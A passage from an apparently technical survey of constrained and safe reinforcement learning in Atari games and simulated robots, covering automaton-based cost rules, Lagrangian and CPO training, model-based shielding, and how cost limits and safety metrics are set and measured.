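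Seaquest needs a longer rule because the submarine also moves vertically and diagonally. The rule forbids any sequence of up to four moves that returns the submarine to where it began. A short program wrote out all the sequences, and the resulting expression is 7,320 characters long. The much simpler "no overactuating" rule forbids four moves in a row in the same direction.

Neither pattern does any harm in an Atari game. The rules make more sense for robots, where Quint and colleagues had physical damage in mind.

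Two other rules depend on what is on the screen. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. If the paddle is more than 10 pixels to the left of the ball and the agent doesn't move right, the translation function outputs L. The mirror case gives R, and anything else gives 0. Three Ls or three Rs in a row break the rule, and a 0 or the opposite letter resets the count. So L, L, 0, L, L is allowed, but one more L is a violation. The rule treats failing to chase the ball as unsafe, which is closer to poor play than to harm. The 10-pixel limit was also too strict for good play when the rule was enforced absolutely.

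The danger-zone rule in Space Invaders concerns enemy bullets just above the player's ship. The translation function finds the nearest bullet and reports whether it is to the left, to the right or overhead, and whether it is within 12 pixels, within 24 or farther away. The agent breaks the rule if a bullet is within 12 pixels and it doesn't dodge. Dodging means moving right if the bullet is on the left, or moving in either direction if it is overhead. Because this cost applies before the ship is hit, the agent can incur it for taking a risk even if the ship is not hit.

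Rules that depend on history are a problem for a DQN agent, which chooses its action from the last four frames and has no record of its own moves. The same four frames can follow different histories, and moving right may have a cost of 1 after one history and 0 after another. To remove the ambiguity, Quint and colleagues tested three kinds of extra input to the network: the automaton's current state, with a separate input for each possible state; the last ten actions; and a learned summary of the automaton's state.

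### A dense cost that gives warning

A cost that appears only when a pattern is complete tells the agent little about the moves leading up to it. The 2020 revision adds a *dense cost*, which changes at every step as the agent gets closer to a violation or farther away. It is built on a *potential*, a number attached to each state q of the automaton:

$$\Phi(q) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t(q)/t_0}$$

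Here t(q) is the expected number of steps from q until a violation, estimated from the agent's own play, and t₀ is a baseline number of steps. With a baseline of 40 steps, the potential is 0.5 when a violation is expected in 40 steps and 0.84 when it is expected in 10. The potential approaches 1 as a violation gets close and 0 as violations become very rare.

The extra cost for moving from q to q′ is

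$$\gamma\,\Phi(q') - \Phi(q)$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, going from 40 expected steps to 10 adds a cost of 0.99 × 0.84 − 0.5, or about 0.33, before any scaling. Going straight back adds a cost of about −0.35. With that second cost discounted by one step, the round trip has a total cost of about −0.01, which is a small gain for the agent.

This near-cancellation is why the dense cost is meant to leave the best policy unchanged. When the extra costs for a whole episode of T steps are discounted and added up, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

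$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(q_T) - \Phi(q_0)$$

The first term shrinks towards zero in a long game. The second term is the same for every policy because the automaton always starts in the same state. Adding the same amount to every policy's cost can't change which policy is best, but the agent still gets feedback at each step as it learns.

The argument assumes that the potential is fixed, but the estimate of t(q) shifts as the agent changes its play. The 2019 version used a different potential, based on how often a visit to each automaton state led to a violation later in the episode, and updated it only between episodes. Its dense form also had no separate charge for violations. With full refunds, violations would therefore have added no net cost in the long run. Quint and colleagues avoided this by withholding the refund when the automaton restarted after a violation, so each violation left a permanent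 loss that deliberately changed the best policy.

### What the rules did in Atari

The Atari experiments used fixed penalties and no cost limits. In the 2020 revision, DQN agents trained for 10 million steps, with at least 15 pairs of random seeds for each setting. The clearest success was the overactuation rule in Breakout, where violations fell from 13.59 to 0.45 per 100 steps with no loss of score. Each violation takes four moves, so more than half of the original agents' moves were part of forbidden runs.

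Even without a penalty, the baseline agent never broke the danger-zone rule, so the rule couldn't show whether any method improved safety.

The 2019 version reports totals per game and separates the effect of the penalty from that of the extra input. Each cell in this table gives the average score, then the average number of violations. The last two columns use a penalty of 10 per violation.

| Game and rule | No penalty | Penalty only | Penalty and automaton state |
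|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, overactuating | 27.1 / 60.8 | 24.2 / 4.9 | 21.3 / 0.2 |
| Breakout, dithering | 28.0 / 68.4 | 25.5 / 0.3 | 26.5 / 0.2 |
| Space Invaders, overactuating | 249 / 99.4 | 267 / 16.8 | 248 / 0.6 |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 275 / 3.4 | 247 / 2.2 | 252 / 0.3 |
| Seaquest, overactuating | 940 / 57.7 | 1,389 / 14.6 | 1,474 / 0.8 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 1,308 / 6.1 | 633 / 3.5 | 1,311 / 0.9 |

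The penalty reduced violations in every row, and giving the agent the automaton's state reduced them further. That further reduction was largest for overactuating in Space Invaders, from almost 17 violations per game with the penalty alone to less than one. An agent apparently learns a rule about sequences much more easily if its input includes how far into the sequence it is.

Seaquest shows a trade-off between score and violations. For dithering, the penalty alone nearly halved violations but also halved the score, and adding the automaton's state recovered the lost points. For overactuating, the learned summary of the automaton gave the highest score of any version, 1,644, but with 12 violations per game instead of 0.8.

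Quint and colleagues also suggest that rules can raise scores by steering agents away from useless moves during training. The evidence for this in Seaquest is weak. The two agents in the "No penalty" column were trained in the same way, without any rule, yet they averaged 940 and 1,308 points, so gains of a few hundred points could easily be luck. Most of the falls in violations are too large to be luck, although violations in Breakout were spread very unevenly across games. Overactuating had a mean of 61 and a standard deviation of 337, so a small number of games must have contained most of the violations.

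In a stricter version, a program checked each action against the automaton and, if it would complete a forbidden pattern, used the agent's next choice instead. This guarantees zero violations as long as the program is running. When the program was removed, some agents behaved much worse than agents that had never been restricted. In Breakout, agents trained with the program and tested without it overactuated 1,485 times per game, compared with 61 for the baseline. They had received no penalty for choosing a blocked action, so training did not discourage them from choosing it. Saunders and colleagues did penalise blocked attempts. Agents that could see the automaton's state had 52 violations.

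### The same rules on simulated robots

The 2019 version also tried the rules on two simulated machines, with a separate automaton for each joint. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with six joints, a penalty of 10 for dithering raised the reward from 1,555 to 2,524 and reduced violations from 83 to 62 per episode. A penalty of 1,000 reduced violations to 17 but also lowered the reward to 639. These rewards overstate typical performance because each is the average of the 100 best episodes.

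One rule for Reacher, a robot arm, changed its threshold with the distance to the target. By the end of training, no agent broke the rule, with or without a penalty, but most penalised agents still scored somewhat better. Quint and colleagues take this as a sign that a rule can affect what an agent tries early in training even if it doesn't change the final number of violations.

The 2020 revision also varies the penalty on six Safety Gym tasks, in which one of three robots (a point, a car or a four-legged "doggo") either reaches goals or presses buttons. For each way of shaping the reward, it plots performance against violations and marks the Pareto-optimal settings. This is fairer than comparing methods at a single penalty, since a method can look safe just because the penalty is large.

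Later work has kept the automaton but questioned adding up costs. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) argues that when a rule must never be broken, predicting the sum of all future costs is unnecessarily hard, because the agent only has to predict whether a violation will occur. The method gives each step a positive number if it is safe and a negative one if it isn't, then learns whether the lowest future number will be positive or negative. In Freeway, it would treat a future with one hit and a future with nine as equally bad, so it suits a limit of zero hits but not a limit of three.

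### Costs for unnatural movement

Trained agents in 3D games often dither, shaking from side to side or spinning on the spot, which people find unsettling to watch or play against. In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) assigned a cost to both the shaking and the spinning in Banana Collector, a fruit-gathering game, and in tasks from DMLab-30, a set of 3D environments.

They also turned the usual constraint around. Instead of maximising reward under a cost limit, their agent minimises cost while keeping its return above a floor:

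$$\min_{\pi} J_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_r(\pi) \ge V_{\text{th}}$$

They suggest a floor of 80% of the best return achieved without the costs, because nobody knows in advance how much shaking is acceptable, and some may be necessary to collect bananas at all. In the Freeway example with invented numbers, the best policy makes 32 crossings, so the floor would be 25.6. The policy that waits for gaps, with 27 crossings and 2 hits, would be the best choice, and staying on the kerb wouldn't qualify.

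During training, the weight on the cost stays small until the return nears the floor, so the agent can learn the game first. The resulting agents shook and spun much less and performed about as well as before. They also outscored human players, shaking less than people did but spinning slightly more. But a floor on performance is hard to defend for serious harms, because it trains the agent to accept any amount of harm needed to reach the required score.

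### Cost functions written by language models

People wrote all the costs so far by hand. In *E2CFD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a language model does much of this work. The model receives the task description, the safety requirement and the code of the original reward and cost, and writes several candidate cost functions. A filter rejects code that doesn't run, and a person rejects candidates that plainly contradict the requirement. Agents then train briefly with the remaining candidates, and a scoring function, also written by the model, rates the results. The method combines the candidates in proportion to their scores and returns the combination to the model for another round.

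The test was a single Safety Gym task in which a simple robot had to reach a goal while avoiding fixed hazards. An agent trained on reward alone entered hazardous areas 0.22 times per episode. An agent trained with the generated costs never entered them and still always reached the goal. Rating the candidates earlier in training cut the running time from 1.6 to 1.08 times that of the ordinary agent, but the robot then entered hazardous areas 0.023 times per episode. One static task with three random seeds is weak evidence for a method meant to handle any safety requirement.

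The generated function is called a cost, but it is added directly to the reward as a penalty. It is used only to help train the agent, and safety is still measured by the suite's own count of hazards. A benchmark has to keep the training penalty separate from the safety measure. If the language model could also rewrite the official cost, an agent might appear safer because the new function missed more of the harm.

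*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROCO, a successor with stronger checks. PROCO trains agents from recordings that contain almost no accidents. Such recordings are misleading because they can include states that look safe but from which an accident is unavoidable, such as a robot rolling towards an obstacle too fast to stop. PROCO prompts a language model to write a cautious cost function that also marks states close to danger as unsafe. The function must flag every one of up to 100 known unsafe examples. The share of safe recordings it flags must also fall within a set range, which rules out a function that marks nearly everything as dangerous. If the function fails either check, the model gets feedback and tries again.

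PROCO then learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to simulate accidents missing from the recordings. Xue and colleagues added it to three existing methods and tested them on 17 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. With the best of the three, the average cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, on a scale where anything up to 1 counts as safe, and the number of tasks with a safe result rose from 0 to 15. Many of these agents were safe partly because they achieved very little, as the average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the recordings.

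Safety got much worse when the researchers stopped asking the language model for a cautious function, and when they removed the checks against recorded data. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, but agents trained with functions from DeepSeek R1 were less safe.

Neither method has been tested on an arcade game, though the checks would be easy to run on one. A designer could cause a hundred collisions in Freeway in an afternoon and see whether the generated function detects them all.

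## Training agents to respect the costs

Most of the Atari experiments so far turned costs into a fixed penalty, so someone had to choose its size. Constrained training algorithms start from the cost limit instead and work out the penalty as the agent learns. The most common approach is the Lagrangian method.

### The Lagrangian method

The method combines the reward, the cost and the limit in a single expression:

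$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ acts as a penalty per unit of cost and can't be negative. Training adjusts the policy to increase L and adjusts λ to decrease it, which means raising λ when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent can train on an ordinary reward of r − λc.

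PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues used in 2019, combines this idea with PPO. It learns separate value estimates for reward and cost, as *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes. One round of training goes like this:

1. The agent plays a batch of games with its current policy, and the software records the reward and the cost of every step separately.
2. One network, the reward critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from each state. A second network, the cost critic, does the same for cost.
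3. For each action the agent took, the algorithm estimates how much more reward and how much more cost it led to than the critics expected from that state. These differences are the action's reward advantage and cost advantage.
4. The policy becomes more likely to repeat actions whose reward advantage minus λ times their cost advantage is positive, and less likely to repeat the others.
5. The algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts λ.

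Suppose stepping in front of a car in Freeway has a reward advantage of 0.2 and a cost advantage of 0.4. When λ is 0.3, the combined advantage is 0.08, so the agent does it more often, but when λ is 0.6, the combined advantage falls to −0.04 and the agent does it less often.

The adjustment in the last step is simple. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, write it as

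$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(C - d)\bigr)$$

where C is the cost of the latest episode and α sets how fast the multiplier moves. The designer still has to choose α, but the limit keeps its meaning whatever the value of α.

### A multiplier that swings between two policies

In the earlier example, policy A scored 30 points with 10 hits and policy B scored 24 points with 2 hits. A is better when the penalty per hit is below 0.75, and B is better when it is above. With a limit of 5 hits, the multiplier rises when the agent plays A, because 10 hits is over the limit, and falls when it plays B.

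Suppose α is 0.02, the multiplier starts at zero and the agent always switches at once to the better policy. Each round of A then adds 0.10 to the multiplier and each round of B subtracts 0.06. The agent plays A for eight rounds, which takes the multiplier to 0.80. From then on, it repeats this cycle:

| Round | Multiplier | Policy | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.80 | B | 2 |
| 10 | 0.74 | A | 10 |
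| 11 | 0.84 | B | 2 |
| 12 | 0.78 | B | 2 |
| 13 | 0.72 | A | 10 |
| 14 | 0.82 | B | 2 |
| 15 | 0.76 | B | 2 |
| 16 | 0.70 | A | 10 |

The agent plays A in three rounds out of eight. Over the cycle it averages exactly 5 hits and 26.25 points, the same as the best mixture of the two policies under this limit. But the multiplier never settles on one value, and no single round has 5 hits.

Real agents take time to change their behaviour, which can make the swings wider. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) explains the problem in terms of control engineering. The usual update adds up all past gaps between cost and limit, so the multiplier lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost and is still high after the cost has come down. The paper damps the swings by making the penalty also respond to the current gap and to how fast that gap is changing.

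Agents can still exceed the cost limit during training. In one task from *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), several agents share control of a four-legged robot. Their average cost was zero after 100,000 steps, then rose as they used the room below the limit to earn more reward. It exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 steps before falling back.

The swings matter most when training stops. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual mathematical guarantees apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, with one drawn at random for each use. Almost nobody stores them all, so researchers deploy the last one, which the guarantees don't cover. In the example, that could be policy A, which takes twice the permitted number of hits.

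Lu and colleagues use an older technique, the *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a squared penalty. Leaving out a constant, and written for costs, the agent maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Bigl[\max\Bigl(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Bigr)\Bigr]^2$$

where β sets the strength of the squared term. With λ at 0.75 and β at 1, A is worth about 13.5 and B is worth 24. Playing A three-eighths of the time is worth about 26, more than any other mixture. Under the ordinary Lagrangian, all of these tie at that value of λ. The squared term therefore gives training a reason to settle on the right mixture.

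In a small grid world with a cliff, the proposed method converged smoothly while the usual method kept oscillating. On simulated robots, the proposed method did about as well as PPO-Lagrangian.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

At each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), published by Joshua Achiam and colleagues in 2017, looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current one and whose predicted cost is within the limit. It does this without a multiplier that carries over between updates. To keep the search manageable, CPO assumes that reward and cost change linearly over this short distance, then checks the step before accepting it. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the update ignores reward and only reduces cost, according to *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026). An agent that takes 10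 hits under a limit of 5 would therefore spend its first few updates just learning to get hit less. The calculation takes a lot of computation for large networks, and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) also attributes weak results to CPO's approximations.

### Joysticks, pixels and Q-learning

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on simulated robots. PPO also works with a joystick, since its policy can assign a probability to each of the 18 actions. Many Atari agents, however, descend from DQN and use Q-learning, so they have no separate policy to adjust. A network estimates the future reward of each action, called its Q-value, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value.

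The simplest way to add a multiplier is to train the network on r − λc, as Girstl and colleagues did with their baseline agent, SafeDQN. Every estimate in the network then depends on λ, so after a large change in the multiplier the agent must slowly relearn all its Q-values. If the software clips rewards, it should do so before subtracting the cost, or clipping will cap the penalty as it did in Space Invaders.

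The alternative is to learn separate estimates of reward, Q, and cost, K, and combine them only when choosing an action, by picking the one with the highest Q − λK. Suppose that in Freeway, moving up has a Q of 12 and a K of 3, while waiting has a Q of 11.5 and a K of 2. With λ at 0.4, Q − λK is 10.8 for moving up and 10.7 for waiting, so the agent moves up. Raising λ to 0.6 changes these values to 10.2 and 10.3, so the agent waits instead, without any retraining. Its estimates do become somewhat outdated, because they predict reward and cost under its old behaviour.

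The best policy under a constraint often has to choose randomly between actions, but a Q-learning agent always picks the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional exploration. In the A and B example, it could only switch back and forth between A and B as the multiplier changed.

The other problem is that the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that such errors affect rewards and costs unequally, so the agent overemphasises one or the other. Across 24 Safety Gym set-ups, two standard algorithms usually collected rewards well only when they almost ignored costs. Those algorithms control robots by maximising a learned Q-value. The same overestimation occurs in Q-learning with joystick actions, but nobody seems to have measured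 its effect on costs in Atari games.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) avoids multipliers. It works out which actions are safe in each state, and the agent chooses the best of those. It applies the same restriction when it calculates Q-values:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a \,\in\, S(s')} Q(s', a)$$

Here y is the value the network learns to predict, s′ is the next state and S(s′) is the set of actions that are safe there. Without restricting the next action to S(s′), the agent would overrate positions that are valuable only if it can take a forbidden action next, such as the edge of a lane from which it could advance only by walking through a car.

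Image input makes learning about costs harder. In Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks, the robot receives lidar readings that locate the hazards, whereas an Atari agent must work out from the screen which shapes are dangerous. Constrained training can also be done from pixels, and Tomilin and colleagues ran standard constrained algorithms on images from Doom. But most published settings and software are for robots. To compare SafeDQN with other methods, Girstl and colleagues had to use an experimental discrete-action version of OmniSafe, a common library of constrained algorithms.

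### Recent algorithms

Several new constrained algorithms from 2025 and 2026 try to fix the weakness of limits that apply only on average. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) penalises only the part of each episode's cost that exceeds the limit, so a low-cost episode can't offset a high-cost one. In a task where a simulated car drives to goals past hazards, with a limit of 25, its agent exceeded the limit in 9% of episodes. A version that constrained only the average exceeded it in 36%, although its average cost of 24.4 was within the limit. The stricter agent earned slightly less reward, 33.3 instead of 34.0. It also takes the limit as an input, so a user can change the limit after training.

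Hazra and colleagues' algorithm, IP3O, gives the agent a small bonus for staying under the cost limit. The bonus levels off as the cost falls and gradually turns into a penalty as the cost rises past the limit. They tested the algorithm on simulated robots and in a driving simulator. *SB-TRPO* (2025) is designed for constraints that an agent must never break, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the total cost with a condition on survival. Both report tests on Safety Gymnasium. Girstl and colleagues used a grid world for their main method, which predicts where the agent will go separately from what each place will cost, so only the cost predictions need retraining if the designer changes the cost function.

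Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, studied a problem similar to the forgetting that Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong. Their simulated robots lose a leg and get it back at intervals of a million steps. Existing methods generally could not both stay within the limits and retain earlier skills.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to test any of these algorithms on an arcade game. Goodall and Belardinelli have run several safety experiments on Atari games, but their work focuses on shielding.

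### A shield that imagines the game

Goodall and Belardinelli began this work in 2023 with an agent based on DreamerV2. DreamerV2 learns a *world model*, a network that compresses the screen into a short description and predicts how the description changes after each action. The agent can then practise inside the model instead of in the game. They also trained the model to predict cost, using the 2021 safety labels. The cost is zero in a safe state and a fixed positive number in an unsafe one.

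The agent has two policies, both of which practise in imagined play. The *task policy* learns to maximise reward. The *safe policy* learns to minimise cost and ignores the score. Before each move, a shield decides which of them acts:

1. The model simulates 512 possible futures, each 15 steps long, with the task policy in control.
2. The shield adds up the predicted cost of each future. Two further networks, the *safety critics*, estimate the cost that would come later, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps, or two seconds. The shield uses the lower of their estimates, because overestimates would make the agent too timid.
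3. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, the task policy acts. Otherwise, the safe policy chooses the move.

The 99% is a required safety level of 90% plus a margin of 9 points for estimation error, so the shield hands over control when at least six of the 512 futures are unsafe. Unlike the earlier shield that saved and restored the emulator, this one needs no simulator and runs during training.

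In Assault, the rule was that lasers must not hit the player and the gun must not overheat. The Seaquest rule was longer. The submarine must not run out of oxygen or get hit, and it may surface only in one of three situations:

- It has six divers on board.
- It has at least one diver and its oxygen is below 16 units.
- Its oxygen is below 4 units, with or without a diver.

The last of these permits something the game punishes, since surfacing without a diver costs a life.

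| | DreamerV2 | DreamerV2 with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Assault, violations | 11,726 | 8,579 |
| Assault, best score | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest, violations | 15,697 | 4,889 |
| Seaquest, best score | 11,400 | 7,040 |

The shield cut violations by 27% in Assault and by 69% in Seaquest. The best score rose by 65% in Assault and fell by 38% in Seaquest, though Goodall and Belardinelli describe the Seaquest result as "comparable performance". They may have been referring to the training curves, since a best score comes from one lucky episode. For the same reason, the gain in Assault is weak evidence that the shield improves scores.

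Every figure comes from a single random seed, so a second run of either agent might have given quite different numbers. Training lasted only 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual 200 million. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge both limitations and call the results "far from complete".

### Five games and a Lagrangian baseline

Their follow-up, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, moved to DreamerV3 and five games. It added a version of DreamerV3 trained with an augmented Lagrangian, making it one of the few direct tests of the Lagrangian method on Atari. The simpler Seaquest rule let the submarine surface whenever it had a diver. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent had to avoid crashing, and in Kung-Fu Master it had to avoid losing lives or energy. Each cell gives the best score, then the number of violations during training.

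| Game | DreamerV3 | With shield | With Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 14,738 / 18,745 | 44,467 / 12,638 | 19,832 / 16,802 |
| Double Dunk | 24 / 877,499 | 24 / 66,248 | 24 / 359,018 |
| Enduro | 2,369 / 167,933 | 2,367 / 132,147 | 2,365 / 174,217 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 97,000 / 427,476 | 117,200 / 10,936 | 97,200 / 567,559 |
| Seaquest | 4,860 / 73,641 | 145,550 / 40,147 | 1,940 / 64,679 |

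The shielded agent had fewer violations than plain DreamerV3 in every game, and its best score was higher or almost the same. The reductions in Kung-Fu Master (97%) and Double Dunk (92%) are so large that they are unlikely to be luck. In Enduro, the shield removed only 21% of violations, and IQN and Rainbow, which ignored costs, had fewer violations than the shielded agent.

These are again single runs of 40 million frames, so the smaller differences may be unreliable. In Assault, where both studies used the same rule, the unshielded agent committed 11,726 violations with DreamerV2 and 18,745 with DreamerV3. That difference is larger than the shield's effect in either study.

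Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that scores held up because reward and safety are aligned in these games. The shield might lower scores much more if the harmful event earned points, as punching monkeys does in Kangaroo.

They also prove that the shield's estimates are reliable if the world model is accurate enough. To keep the error within 0.09 over a look-ahead of 30 steps, the model must estimate the probability of every next-step outcome to within 0.003. They call this assumption "quite strong", though it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety. Early in training, the model is far less accurate than that, and the safe policy hasn't yet learned to avoid anything. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends the method beyond Atari.

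The Lagrangian agent did poorly. It reduced violations by 59% in Double Dunk and by 10 to 12% in Assault and Seaquest, but it had more violations than plain DreamerV3 in the other two games. These results are weak evidence of how well the method could work in arcade games, because the agent used default settings for Safety Gym. Those settings included a multiplier of one-millionth, presumably its starting value, which would have almost no effect on an Atari score until it had grown enormously. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the method needs more careful tuning.

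The Lagrangian agent's cost limit was about 9, just under the cost of 10 for each violation. The paper reports the agent's total violations during training, but not whether the trained agent stayed within the limit.

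## Setting the cost limit and scoring the results

A cost limit normally applies to the average over many episodes. An agent with no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 500 in the hundredth averages 5 per episode, and so does an agent with a cost of 5 in every episode. Both meet a limit of 5, and the Lagrangian method treats them the same because it uses only the average.

Researchers can only estimate the average cost from a finite number of test episodes, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and it's easy to miss a rare disaster. If each episode has a 1% chance of costing 500, a test of ten episodes will show no cost about 90% of the time, and a test of 100 will show none 37% of the time.

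Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, looked for this problem in five standard constrained algorithms on three robot navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. The ten episodes with the highest costs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the overall average was also above the limit, so an ordinary test would have failed the agent. The exception was CPO on the easiest task, which had an average cost of 19 overall and 139 in its ten worst episodes.

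### Stricter limits

A *chance constraint* caps the probability that the total cost of an episode, C, exceeds a limit ℓ:

$$P(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon$$

With ℓ = 5 and ε = 0.02, at most 2% of Freeway games may contain more than five hits. The same idea is called *value at risk* in finance.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 10%. The strictest requirement is that no episode exceeds the limit. With a limit of zero, this means the harmful event never happens.

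Here is how the two agents from the start of this section compare:

| | Cost of 5 every time | Cost of 500 once in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 5 | 5 |
| Episodes above 5 | 0% | 1% |
| Average of the worst 10% | 5 | 50 |
| Worst episode | 5 | 500 |

Both agents satisfy the chance constraint with ε = 0.02, because it counts an episode that costs 500 the same as one that costs 6. Only the first agent satisfies a CVaR limit of 5. But if even one harmful event is intolerable, the second agent is arguably better, since 99% of its episodes are harmless.

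The worst episodes are the hardest to measure. *BCPPO* (2026) reports the average of the worst 5% of episodes, but it tests each policy on only 20 episodes, so that average is based on one episode.

Training with a chance constraint has a similar difficulty. If only 2% of episodes exceed the limit, the agent has few examples to learn from. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, get around this with an upper bound on the probability that uses every episode. The bound, Cantelli's inequality, needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode cost. For a mean below the limit,

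$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2}$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1} \;\le\; \ell$$

For ε = 0.02 the square root is exactly 7, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit.

The Cantelli bound is very cautious because it has to hold for any distribution of costs. Suppose hits in Freeway happen independently and average two per game, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The true chance of more than five hits is then 1.7%, which meets the requirement. But to satisfy the Cantelli bound, the designer would have to raise the limit to about 12.

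Tangri and Calliess tested their method, Canary, with ε = 0.02 on two robot tasks and a four-by-four frozen lake where each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost. Canary kept violations below 2% in 100%, 87% and 87% of training runs on the three tasks. The closest competing method, a version of CPO with a CVaR limit, did so in 0%, 87% and 53%. But Canary earned less reward than that method on every task, averaging 0.67 on the lake compared with 0.93. Only 0.2% of Canary's episodes exceeded the limit in the task where every run stayed below 2%, a tenth of what the constraint allowed.

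Assuming that costs follow a bell curve would make the limit less conservative, but much too optimistic. Tangri and Calliess calculate that this assumption would have understated the violation rate on the two robot tasks by factors of about 30,000 and two million.

An agent may also be unable to meet a stricter limit. On a navigation task with many hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of tighter constraint, and the return collapsed before the worst episodes came within the limit. On two running and hopping tasks, several methods succeeded without losing much return. One was an ordinary Lagrangian agent whose limit on average cost was set below the real limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that success depends on whether the agent can regularly produce episodes that are both safe and high-scoring. The designer of an arcade benchmark could check this before choosing a limit.

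### Cost per episode, per step or per point

Every game of Freeway lasts the same amount of time, but in a game with lives, a better player survives longer and has more time to cause harmful events. The invented figures below are for three agents playing Space Invaders, where the harmful event is shooting one's own barriers.

| Agent | Decisions per game | Points per game | Barrier shots per game | Shots per 1,000 decisions | Shots per 1,000 points |
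|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies early | 1,000 | 200 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Plays well | 4,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Hides | 4,000 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 40 |

Which agent looks safest depends on how cost is measured. Cost per game favors agents that die early, cost per decision favors agents that hide, and cost per point favors agents that play well.

Cost per game is the natural measure if the designer cares about the total damage done in one game. But an agent can reduce it by losing its lives quickly. Roy and colleagues note that, more generally, penalties can encourage an agent to end the episode as soon as possible. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, found a case where short episodes made training look safer than it was. In a task where a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit and episodes can end early, one algorithm had a lower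 cost per episode than another, but its episodes were also much shorter.

Cost per decision removes the advantage of dying early, but an agent can lower it by doing nothing for long stretches. Cost per point removes the advantage of idling, but it lets an agent make up for harm by scoring more, which a separate cost is supposed to prevent. It is also undefined for an agent that scores zero. For most arcade games, the best choice is probably to report cost per game, cost per decision and average game length.

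### What discounting does to a limit

Many CMDP definitions discount the cost as well as the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a hit at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). At fifteen decisions a second, step 1,000 comes 67 seconds into the game, roughly halfway through Freeway. The first 100 decisions, which take less than seven seconds, carry 63% of the total weight. An agent could therefore meet a discounted limit by being careful at the start and reckless afterwards.

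When researchers train with discounted costs but test with undiscounted ones, as Tetteh and Fleming do, the same limit allows different amounts of cost in training and testing. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* converts a limit of d per episode into d(1 − γ) per decision, which is correct for a discounted total over an endless episode. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 3 per episode becomes 0.03 per decision, which would allow about 61 hits over the 2,048 decisions in a game of Freeway.

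### Limits as frequencies

If the cost is always 0 or 1, the designer can avoid most of these problems by limiting how often it is 1. Roy and colleagues set their limits this way, and convert a discounted total cost to a frequency by dividing it by the sum of the discount weights. In practice they use the plain average instead, so late steps in an episode count as much as early ones. They discount only when training the network that predicts future costs.

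A frequency limit may be impossible to meet even when it is easy to state. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing and the agent's performance collapsed, even though they replaced the rule with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. Rescaling the reward and cost weights to always sum to 1 prevented the collapse. A limit of zero hits in Freeway could cause the same problem, because sticky actions may make some hits unavoidable.

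A frequency also doesn't show how the harm is spread out. Contact with cars on 1% of decisions could mean 20 brief touches or one long one.

### Measuring the final policy and the training

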